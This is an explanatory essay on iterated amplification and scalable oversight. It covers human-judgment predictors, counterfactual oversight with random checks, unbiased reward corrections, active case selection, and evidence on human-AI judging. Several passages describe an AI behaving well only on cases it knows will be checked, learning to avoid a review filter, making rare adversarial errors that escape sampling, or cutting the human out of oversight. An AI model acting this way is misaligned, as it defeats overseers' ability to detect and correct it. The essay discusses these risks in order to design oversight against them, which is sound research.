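Language models are now very good at predicting human judgments of simple factual matters. In *MKA* (2026), an AI grader checked professional work against specific criteria, such as whether a calculated value was correct. It agreed with human graders 96.2% of the time, while the human graders agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. An H' that only had to make judgments like these would need little human help.

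Agreement is much lower when someone has to judge a whole piece of work. *GDPval* (2025) asked experts to compare finished work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an AI grader trained for the task agreed with them 66% of the time. If people disagree this often, H' will learn something different depending on who plays H.

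The gap was wider for AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked researchers to rate research proposals, then tested whether AI models preferred the same ones. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models were close to chance.

The researchers' own estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs. Afterwards, it was 68% among judgments in which they had strong confidence, and it rose to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. One reader in the *TASTE* discussion on the forum LessWrong estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. For H', this suggests that fewer careful judgments may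 make better training data than many quick ones.

Training a model on human judgments can make it much better at predicting them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated ideas based on the scientists' own recent papers. Models that received only instructions predicted the ratings poorly, with correlations of at most 0.35. Bao and colleagues then trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on the ratings. In biology and social science, it correctly predicted which of two ideas a scientist would rate higher 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the field and the quality being rated.

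For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that peer reviewers at academic conferences agreed on 61% of pairs. The reviewers were judging different material, so the comparison doesn't prove the model reached human level. But the model's result is some of the best evidence that a predictor like H' could learn expert judgment. The ratings came from 6,749 scientists who took an average of 15 minutes each, or about 1,700 hours in total.

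Predicting one particular person is harder. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict each participant's answers in 19 new studies, given that person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across participants, the correlation between real and predicted answers averaged only 0.20. The predictions scored 74.8% for closeness to the real answers with the personal information and 73.4% without it, while random answers scored 62.9%.

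Peng and colleagues supplied the personal information in the prompt, and training a model on it might have worked better. But Bao and colleagues trained their model on data from thousands of scientists, so its success doesn't show that a model can capture what is distinctive about one of them. An H' that missed what is distinctive about H would teach X the judgments of a typical person, even if the developer had chosen H for unusually good judgment.

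In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, to predict human behavior using more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' behavior better than specialized psychological models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's answers to logical reasoning problems better than the original language model did, although the researchers had deliberately left such problems out of its training data.

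Pirolli and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models people's behavior without modeling the thinking behind it. H' only has to predict what H does, so this may not matter while X's answers resemble those in the transcripts. It could matter a great deal when X starts giving kinds of answers that H has never seen. A predictor that has learned how H thinks might still get H's response right, while one that has learned only patterns in H's past decisions might not.

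A model that fails to predict people may still have good judgment. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI models could design and interpret experiments, and measured their success by the results. The best model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. However, iterated amplification is for tasks whose results developers can't measure, since they could otherwise train an AI directly on those results.

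### How well models split up real tasks

Language models now routinely choose their own subquestions, which was only a prospect in 2018. In the method from *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the model decides how to divide a long input and when to call another copy of a language model on part of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, using this method, beat the larger GPT-5 on difficult tests with long inputs and cost less per query.

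*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a system even closer to Amplify. A model calls itself on a subproblem and gets back only the final answer, just as H receives only X's answer to a subquestion. The paper proves that such a model can solve problems that need computation exponential in the size of its working memory.

The splits are often good enough to solve the problem. *STaD* (2026) had one model write intermediate steps for benchmark problems, then gave another model the steps and their answers but not the original question. The second model reached the correct final answer for 99% of the problems in two datasets and 88% in a third.

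A good split can also make up for a weaker model. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compared nine models, from one small enough to run on a personal computer to one of the most capable available. All nine scored the same on the subtasks, but the stronger models did better on the one task that didn't split into parts. The quality of the split matters too. In *StructRL* (2026), a robot-control system trained on subtasks that a language model wrote, and its success rate fell from 49.1% to 45.7% when a weaker model wrote them.

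Splitting works less well for tasks that require a long series of actions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) notes that adding agents improved results on fixed problems such as short programming exercises. When agents had to keep interacting with an environment, performance depended mainly on coordination overhead and the spread of errors between agents. Managing a large computer network, one of the original examples of a task beyond human scale, is much more like these interactive tasks.

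All these experiments judged a split mainly by whether it helped to solve the task, but H' also has to split the task as H would. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It compared a model's splits with reference versions that people had checked, and found most of the model's splits usable. But the tasks were questions with known answers, where the right steps are fairly clear.

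A person comparing two transit systems has more freedom in choosing subquestions. One person might ask about the disruption during construction, while another might ask only about the price. Both could be sensible, but X would learn a different idea of what makes a transit system good from each. To check whether H' had learned the right one, a developer would have to compare its subquestions with those that the same person asked about new designs.

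## Consulting the human on a small share of cases

A predictor of human judgments has to learn from real ones, which requires choosing the cases a person will judge. Christiano's simplest method is to choose them at random. In counterfactual oversight, an AI consults a person on a small random sample of its decisions, but handles every decision according to what it predicts the person would say.

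Christiano sets out the idea in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* and contrasts it with three familiar arrangements. A machine can act entirely by itself, it can do what a person tells it to (a human in the loop), or it can act while a person watches and sometimes overrules it (a human on the loop). With a human in the counterfactual loop, each decision goes like this:

1. The system flips a biased coin, which comes up heads with a very small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or once in 100,000 decisions.
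2. Without knowing how the coin landed, the system predicts what the person would say if it came up heads.
3. The system acts on that prediction straight away, whether the coin came up heads or tails.
4. If it was heads, the person receives the relevant context and gives a judgment, possibly long after the decision.

A system that makes a million decisions a day would send ten of them to the person. At 15 minutes each, that is two and a half hours of work.

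The system never has to wait for the person's answer before acting. A trading system could buy an asset within seconds, and the person could take hours to decide whether it should have. The person can therefore be more careful than someone who has to approve each trade as it happens. A group that decides slowly could even take the person's place, and Christiano's extreme example is a "democracy-in-the-loop".

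Trading also shows why it helps to predict a person's reaction instead of following a rule. A system that buys any asset whose price should be higher tomorrow might buy one that is frozen and can't be sold, or one that causes legal or political trouble. Nobody can list every such exception in advance, but a system that predicts a person's reaction can avoid purchases the person would object to.

In iterated amplification, the coin would determine which training episodes the person judges, and the probability of heads would be the query rate, ε.

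### Why random checks represent the rest

If a developer reviewed everything an AI did in its first week and nothing afterwards, the AI might do well that week and badly later, when it met new kinds of cases. If the AI could tell which cases people would check, it could also learn to behave well only on those. But if every decision has the same chance of review, and the AI can't tell which ones will be reviewed, the checked decisions differ from the unchecked ones only by chance.

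The margin of error in an estimate based on human reviews depends on the number of decisions reviewed and hardly at all on the share. If a person reviews 10,000 decisions chosen at random from a billion and objects to 100, the rate of objectionable decisions is about 1%, with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points. The margin would be the same if the 10,000 came from a trillion decisions.

One of Christiano's two reasons for keeping the rate above zero is that people need practice, since someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do. He considers this a very weak requirement because it applies to the person, not to each machine. One person could stay in practice by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines.

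The other reason is that the predictor needs data, though it needs less if it understands people well. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" knows that the speaker would object to dropping them, without having seen any boxes dropped. A strong predictor could infer most objections this way, but a weak one might have to consult the person regularly. Even then, many similar systems could share the answers.

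A system with a weak predictor will make mistakes that a person watching it would have caught. Christiano claims only that these mistakes come from bad prediction, not from preferences that differ from the person's. The system might still do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. Developers could test this by recording the context of some decisions, asking people to think about them at length, and checking whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot better predicted the considered answer.

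Counterfactual oversight does not stop an AI from trying to escape oversight, and its predictor is another part that can fail. Christiano accepts that a flexible autonomous system would have many opportunities to cut the person out, and that any successful method must remove either the opportunities or, more likely, the motive.

### Correcting a cheap reward

Random checks can also correct the reward that an AI trains on. In *AI control on the cheap*, Christiano considers an AI that trains on a proxy reward, R, such as how much money it earns. The developer would rather use the overseer's score, A, but can afford it on only a share ε of trials. The proposed rule is:

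```
every trial:                  pay R
a random share ε of trials:   also pay (A − R) / ε
```

The extra reward is zero in most trials and large in a few. On average it is ε × (A − R)/ε = A − R, so the average total is R + (A − R) = A. The rule is therefore unbiased, meaning it gives the right reward on average, no matter how bad R is.

Suppose users rate an answer at 0.8, the overseer would give it 0.3, and ε is 1%. In 99 of 100 trials, the AI receives 0.8. In the other trial, it receives 0.8 + (0.3 − 0.8)/0.01 = −49.2. The total over 100 trials is 79.2 − 49.2 = 30, an average of 0.3 per trial.

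The cost of the rule is noise. The variance of the extra payment is the average of its square, (A − R)²/ε, minus the square of its average, (A − R)²:

```
variance = (A − R)² × (1 − ε) / ε
```

At ε = 1%, the variance is 99 times the squared error of the proxy:

| Typical error, A − R | Size of one correction | Variance | Standard deviation per trial | Standard deviation of an average over 10,000 trials |
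|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 9.95 | 0.0995 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.00995 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.0396 | 0.199 | 0.00199 |

If scores run from 0 to 1, a proxy error of 1 adds noise ten times as large as the scale. With an error of 0.02, the noise is a fifth of the scale, and training can average it out much sooner. If the proxy is ten times as accurate, about a hundredth as many human judgments give the same noise.

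Christiano therefore suggests training a model, A′, to predict A from all available information, including R, and using A′ in place of R. He estimates that ε can then be roughly the model's typical error. With an error of 0.02 and a query rate of 2%, a typical correction is 1, which is no larger than the top ordinary reward, and the variance is about 0.02.

The correction works only if training keeps the rare large values at full size. If the software replaced any reward below −1 with −1 to keep training stable, the average in the example would be 0.782 instead of 0.3, which is almost what it would be if no one had checked.

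### What a small random sample misses

Random checks reveal common errors but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose an AI makes a billion decisions, of which 1,000, or one in a million, are harmful. If people review a random 0.001% of the decisions, which is Christiano's example rate, they review 10,000 and have about a 99% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

Reviewing 10,000 decisions at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. If they all looked fine, the developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the billion decisions were harmful, which allows for up to 300,000 harmful decisions.

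The correction rule doesn't solve this, even though it is unbiased. Suppose the proxy overrates each harmful decision by 1, so that the corrections should add up to −1,000. In about 99 of every 100 training runs they would add up to zero, and in the remaining run they would usually add up to −100,000. The average over many runs is right, but a developer may only do one run.

The query rate would have to be 0.3% to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 1,000 harmful decisions. That is three million reviews, which would take one person 750,000 hours, or 375 years of full-time work.

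A good predictor might avoid these harms anyway, just as someone warned about the boxes knows not to drop them. But reviewing 10,000 random decisions would not show whether it does. Adversarial errors matter so much for the minimum query rate because an adversary can choose errors that are both rare and very damaging.

### Learning from episodes that nobody judges

Most episodes in this scheme have no human score, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would learn nothing from them. Christiano called the problem of using them semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The AI has to do well in every episode but sees its reward in only some of them. One way to measure the cost of learning is:

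```
cost = N + 1000F
```

The quantity to minimize is N + 1,000F, where N is the total number of episodes and F is the number with feedback, so one human judgment counts as much as 1,000 episodes. An algorithm that needs feedback on all of its 1,000 episodes totals 1,001,000. One that needs 100,000 episodes but feedback on only 100 of them totals 200,000, about a fifth as much, despite running a hundred times as many episodes.

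An early experiment suggested that low query rates could work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to a reward function. People with no special expertise compared pairs of short clips of the systems' behavior, giving feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

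Statisticians now call this kind of correction prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that it combines a small labeled sample with predictions for a large unlabeled one. For example, to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot to another, a researcher averages an AI judge's verdicts on all the comparisons, then adds the average difference between the human and AI verdicts on the comparisons that people labeled.

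Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the query rate that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget:

```
ε = √( (cost of AI rating / cost of human rating) × M / (V − M) )
```

V is the variance of the human ratings and M is the average squared difference between the AI and human ratings. If M is almost as large as V or larger, the AI ratings don't help and people should rate everything. With the earlier example costs of $0.01 and $20, the formula gives these results:

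| AI error, M, as a share of V | Best query rate | Budget needed, compared with human ratings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 45 | 52% |
| 10% | 1 in 134 | 11% |
| 1% | 1 in 445 | 1.5% |

All three rates are well above the 1 in 2,000 that Christiano's rule of thumb allows. At 1 in 134, the developer spends about 15 times as much on people as on the AI. The formula is for measuring an average, not for training, but it suggests that spending equally on people and the AI makes sense only when the AI's ratings are already extremely accurate.

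For yes-or-no judgments, M is simply the share of cases on which the AI and the person disagree, and V is at most 0.25. An AI judge that gives definite verdicts and disagrees with people more than a quarter of the time is therefore no help at all if the correction takes those verdicts at full weight. Giving them less weight recovers some benefit. Suppose that both answers are equally common and the AI errs equally often in each direction. If it agrees with people a share p of the time, even unlimited AI verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most (2p − 1)². The agreement rates from the last section would give these savings:

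| Kind of judgment | Agreement with people | Largest saving in human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI safety proposal is better | 60% | 4% |
| Which piece of professional work is better | 66% | 10% |
| Whether work meets a specific criterion | 96.2% | 85% |

Real AI verdicts can be less useful than the simple formula implies. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with people's on a public set of chatbot comparisons. The model and the people agreed 68.34% of the time, but their verdicts had a correlation of 0.18, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 3%. AI judges are least able to replace people on open-ended judgments, which are the ones iterated amplification most needs people to make.

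### Corrections inside a training run

Corrections can improve training more than these savings suggest, at least when the AI labels are wrong at random. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) used preferences between pairs of answers to train a small language model to write positive movie reviews. They deliberately made 40% of the AI labels wrong and supplied the true label for 20% of the pairs. The trained model's reviews beat the original model's in 83.9% of comparisons when training simply mixed the AI and true labels, and in 96.1% when all the labels were true. With a correction, the trained model won 93.3% of comparisons, which closed about three-quarters of the gap.

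The "human" labels in that experiment came from GPT-4o-mini, but Xia and colleagues used real human preferences for summarization, and the correction again beat mixing the labels. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction for image generators matched or beat training on human labels alone.

The number of human labels still limits how precise an unbiased correction can be. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with n human labels, the variance of each training update can't fall below S/n, however many AI labels the developer adds. S measures the part of the human signal that the AI labels don't predict, and it is zero only if the human and AI signals are perfectly correlated.

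Frankel and colleagues get below this limit by accepting some bias. They give the human correction a weight, a, between 0 and 1, and prove that the best weight with plentiful AI labels is:

```
a = B² / (B² + S/n)
```

B is the bias from using the AI labels alone. If S/n is 0.01 and B is 0.1, then a is one-half, and the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased method. If B is much larger, a approaches 1 and the method becomes nearly unbiased.

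In one test, Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels for 1% of the data and AI labels for the rest, a fifth of which they had made wrong at random. It predicted human preferences correctly 77% of the time, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for human labels alone. They also tried real AI judges of varying quality, with human labels for 5% of the data:

| Judge's agreement with people | Human labels only | Labels mixed without correction | Unbiased correction | Biased correction |
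|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The judge in the last row was an untrained model that agreed with people no more often than chance, yet the biased correction still scored five points higher than human labels alone. Its labels carried no information about people's preferences, so at least part of the improvement must come from something else.

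The comparison with mixed labels is easier to interpret. Adding a poor AI judge's verdicts to the human labels was worse than discarding them, while the unbiased correction never did worse than human labels alone. That protection matters more in iterated amplification than in a single training run, because the trained AI helps oversee the next version. If the developer accepts a small bias toward the AI judge's preferences, the trained AI may pass it on to that version.

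### Choosing cases on purpose

Reviewers can find far more harmful decisions if they have help choosing which ones to review. Suppose a filter flags 100,000 of the billion decisions, including 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If people use their 10,000 reviews on a random tenth of the flagged decisions, they can expect to find 90 harmful ones instead of 0.01. But the 100 harmful decisions that the filter missed get no review, and that number will grow if the AI learns to avoid the filter.

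Active learning means choosing the examples whose labels should teach a model the most. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a rule for choosing cases to review without introducing bias. The chance of review should be proportional to the AI rater's typical error on that kind of case, capped at 100%. If the typical error is 0.4 on hard cases and 0.1 on easy ones, people should review hard cases four times as often. Dividing each correction by that case's chance of review then keeps the average unbiased, as long as every case has some chance of review. A correction to a case with a 1% chance, for example, counts 100 times.

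In a test on chatbot comparisons, this rule needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 with a typical error of five percentage points. The test used ten verdicts from a Gemini model in place of each human rating, and a smaller AI model as the AI rater, so it may overstate how well the method works. On another dataset, with real human labels, choosing which cases humans should rate did little better than sampling cases at a fixed rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the AI raters' estimates of their own uncertainty were far from perfect, and that the rule would often have done much better if it had used the true errors.

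The evidence on choosing cases for training is mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with active selection in training models with up to 7 billion parameters on preferences between their own answers. Active selection picked the questions on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in quality. It had no consistent advantage, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which on average lost 9.6 points on general ability tests with random selection and almost nothing with active selection. The random runs varied widely because only some collapsed.

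Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report that choosing pairs with large predicted differences in quality gave equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the labeled data. They compared this method with fixed ways of building a dataset, while Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random choices from the model's latest answers. Those answers may already be so informative that it hardly matters which ones people label.

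Choosing the right cases for people to label seems to matter more when the AI also trains on the rest. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems, treating each model's most common answer as correct. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, because training on wrong answers made the models more likely to repeat them. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the wrong answers.

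They then measured how much a true label would change what the model learned from each problem. Suppose a model gives the answer 12 three times and 15 once. If the true answer is 15, the label reverses what the model learns, because training now rewards 15 instead of discouraging it. If all four answers are wrong, the label only cancels what the model would have learned, so by this measure it is worth half as much. In a preliminary test with a limited number of true labels, using them on the most valuable problems prevented the collapse, while using them on random problems did not.

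That test used the true answers to decide which problems to label, which a developer can't do in practice. Wang and colleagues therefore trained one small model to estimate whether the most common answer was right and another to estimate the value of correcting it. Their method keeps the answers that look reliable, requests true labels for the problems where a correction seems most valuable, and drops the rest. With true labels for 20% of the problems, the method consistently beat training without labels and substantially narrowed the gap to training with true labels for every problem.

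Iterated amplification resembles this experiment more than the one by Oh and colleagues. The AI trains on the human predictor's output for every case the person doesn't see, so training can reinforce the predictor's mistakes. But the math problems had definite answers, and the value of a human judgment is harder to estimate when people disagree.

Choosing carefully which cases humans label can also help less when there are more AI labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) chose which chatbot comparisons humans should label when a biased AI judge was also available. Its method was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than using human labels alone, but its advantage over another selection rule shrank as the number of AI labels grew.

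### Routing cases between people and AI

A developer can also send difficult cases to people and let an AI label the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in several steps:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair of answers.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. People check pairs on which the reward model has little confidence in the language model's label or disagrees with it. Where the disagreement is strongest, the system reverses the label without asking anyone.
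4. The reward model trains again on the human labels and the AI labels that look most reliable, and the process repeats.

On two standard datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries, this method matched the quality of full human labeling with only 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting data beat models trained on the fully human-labeled data.

The method depends on the AI's mistakes looking unusual. If the language model reliably prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn the same preference, and both will confidently choose the wrong label. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a sample of the confident labels, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. That is enough to notice if the AI has badly misunderstood the task, but in a dataset of 100,000 pairs it means fewer than 100 checks, which would find about one mistake if 1% of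 the confident labels were wrong.

Checking a larger random sample of the confident cases would take little extra work. If people label 6,500 of the 100,000 pairs, checking a random 1% of the rest adds 935 labels, or 14% more work. If 2% of the AI's labels on the rest are wrong, people should find about 19 mistakes, enough to show a pattern and to correct the average. But a mistake that occurs once in a million cases has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in those 935 checks.

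## Getting more from each minute of human judgment

After choosing the cases, the developer still has to decide what the person does with each one. The person can spend an hour on one careful judgment or on dozens of quick ones. They can also work alone, with an AI assistant, or on a small piece of the case without seeing the rest.

### A few good labels or many rough ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, put prices on good and rough labels and looked for the best mix. They trained Llama-3 8B, a fairly small open model, on yes-or-no versions of standard tests of reading and common sense. A good label was the test's own answer, at a notional price of $1. A rough label came from a much smaller model and cost $0.10. Llama trained on the rough labels first and then on the good ones. These were the best results for each budget:

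| Budget | Best accuracy | Rough labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying both good and rough labels is worthwhile only on a medium budget. A developer with less money can't afford enough good labels to improve the model much, and with more money, rough labels are a waste because the model soon learns all it can from them. On a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were rough, but the good ones still took about half the money.

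If a careful judgment takes a person 15 minutes and a rough one takes 90 seconds, the $65 budget is equivalent to 16 hours of work and the $1,025 budget to 256 hours. A developer with two days of someone's time should ask for quick judgments, and one with six weeks should spend nearly all of it on careful ones. The 12,500 hours in the earlier budget example are far past the point where careful judgments become the better choice. That point would shift for harder tasks, though, and a hurried person may make different mistakes from a small model.

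Mallen and Belrose also tried to get more from the same labels. Adding two worked examples to each question raised accuracy from 70% to 75% on a $65 budget, and it hardly mattered whether the examples had good labels. On a $257 budget, saving the good labels for questions where the half-trained model's predictions were most uncertain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain little larger than the variation between runs. This method also adds latency, because people can't start labelling until the first stage of training ends.

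Mallen and Belrose's most important result for iterated amplification supports Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of larger models may do best with fewer, more careful judgments. On a broad set of exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. Mallen and Belrose call the GPT-4o-mini result weak evidence, since the training service or the model's earlier training might explain it.

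The labels in these experiments mostly showed the models which of their existing abilities to use. Christiano similarly hopes that people will only need to show the AI what they want. If the model's existing knowledge doesn't include what a person wants, ten labels will not be enough.

A developer can also collect several quick judgments of each case and take the majority. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. A single rating was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six ratings was right 80.6%. If five raters made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Many raters must therefore have made the same mistakes, which extra votes can't correct when most people make them.

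Practice seems to have improved accuracy more than majority voting did. In a later wave with the same pool of raters, a single rating was right 82.7% of the time, more often than the earlier majority vote. Raters in that wave averaged 13 sentences an hour instead of 25, so working more slowly may explain part of the gain. Even at that pace, one rating took less than five minutes, while the five or six ratings in an earlier majority vote took about 13 minutes in total. Training one good judge may therefore be a better use of time than polling several new ones.

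### When the AI is already better than the judge

Iterated amplification makes progress only if H and the copies of A do better together than A does alone. If they do worse, Distill trains A to copy answers worse than its own.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

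The average hides a sharp split:

| Type of experiment | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| The person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

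This is a serious problem for iterated amplification, because A is supposed to overtake H. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, so better explanations may not be enough.

However, most of these experiments were arranged differently from Amplify, in which H divides the question and the AI answers the parts. In the experiments, the AI usually gave a complete verdict and the person decided whether to accept it. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the task the person and the AI would do. They showed a gain of 0.22, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance.

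### Research that only confirms the answer

Judges may also use their extra time badly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The procedure for each was as follows:

1. The participant estimated the probability that each answer was right.
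2. The participant read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and gave a new estimate.
3. The participant researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half the participants also received a list of six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. They got 73% right, and the others got 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting all of them without any research would have worked at least as well. The research took roughly 1,700 hours in total.

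Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many said they believed the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to help a non-expert find the mistake.

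These participants committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's answer, which is a common remedy for overreliance, but it did not prevent the drift. As training data, their judgments would have rewarded many of GPT-4's mistakes, and a human predictor trained on those judgments would have learned to reward them too.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could question a language model freely before answering. Half of them had no other help and were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. The other half also read the model's arguments for both possible answers and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, adds that seeing both arguments didn't make people more accurate overall, but did make them more accurate on the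 questions that the model got wrong, where a judge is most useful.

Recchia and colleagues also looked again at a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model beat both unaided people and the model. On factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer, compared with 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. People did best when they didn't question the model at all. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

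A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking any of the model's work. If the person knows 20% of the answers and the model gets 70% of all questions right, the combined score is 20% + (80% × 70%) = 76%. The six-point advantage over the model comes entirely from what the person already knew. Once the model gets 99% right, the advantage shrinks to 0.2 points, and the person hasn't learned how to find the remaining mistakes.

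### Evidence instead of verdicts

An AI assistant can still make a judge more accurate if it supplies the right material. In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues built an assistant that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, quotes relevant passages, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a level of confidence. Working alone, it was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than the human raters. But on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore sent those sentences to people and tested which parts of the assistant's work helped them.

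The study compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one read opposing cases for and against the sentence. Seeing just the search results and the quoted passages was the only kind of help that made people significantly more accurate overall. Those raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters with no help.

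The quotes raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the assistant's verdict was right, and did no harm where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached 86% where the verdict was right, but where it was wrong they did significantly worse than people with no help, which cancelled the gain. The opposing cases neither helped nor harmed. They were twice as long as any other kind of help, and raters may have ignored them.

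When an assistant copies a passage from a web page, it does the slow work of searching and leaves the judgment to the rater. The rater can check the passage by reading a few sentences. In the freelancer experiment, GPT-4 supplied research questions, which left all the slow work to the participants. A verdict is the quickest help to use, but only because it lets the rater skip both the search and the judgment.

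The quotes raised accuracy by four points, but it is less certain whether they saved any time. Jain and colleagues report how many sentences people rated per hour in each wave, but not for each kind of help.

When the human raters were given quotes and a majority vote settled the uncertain sentences, people and AI together were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Amplify needs this improvement, and it occurred in a task where the AI was better overall. The 91.3% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences. Some of the raters had also taken part in earlier waves.

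In the last wave, with experienced raters, the quotes no longer gave a significant benefit, and the full output with its verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore make experienced raters less accurate. If H does the judging for months, a developer would have to keep testing whether the assistant still helps.

### An AI code reviewer at OpenAI

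OpenAI has tried AI assistance on a much larger scale. In the November 2025 talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described a model that comments on possible bugs in every change developers propose to OpenAI's internal code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive.

The developers had to choose how much the reviewer should report. When they asked GPT-5 for every possible issue, it found many real bugs but also raised many false alarms. Asking only for serious issues reduced the false alarms but made it miss more bugs. Further training and access to all the surrounding code, not just the changed lines, made the reviewer's comments more reliable.

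Trębacz argues that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs both the time spent checking it and the harm of being misled by it. If a missed bug would waste five hours and a comment takes ten minutes to check, the comment needs only a 1 in 30 chance of being right to justify the time spent checking. If it takes an hour to check, it needs a 1 in 5 chance.

Checking a review comment can realistically take an hour. Trębacz more than once dismissed a comment on familiar code, then found after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments also found it hard to tell which were correct, because they had not written the code and didn't have to maintain it. Approval after ten seconds is therefore weak evidence that a comment is right, and no evidence about the bugs that the reviewer missed.

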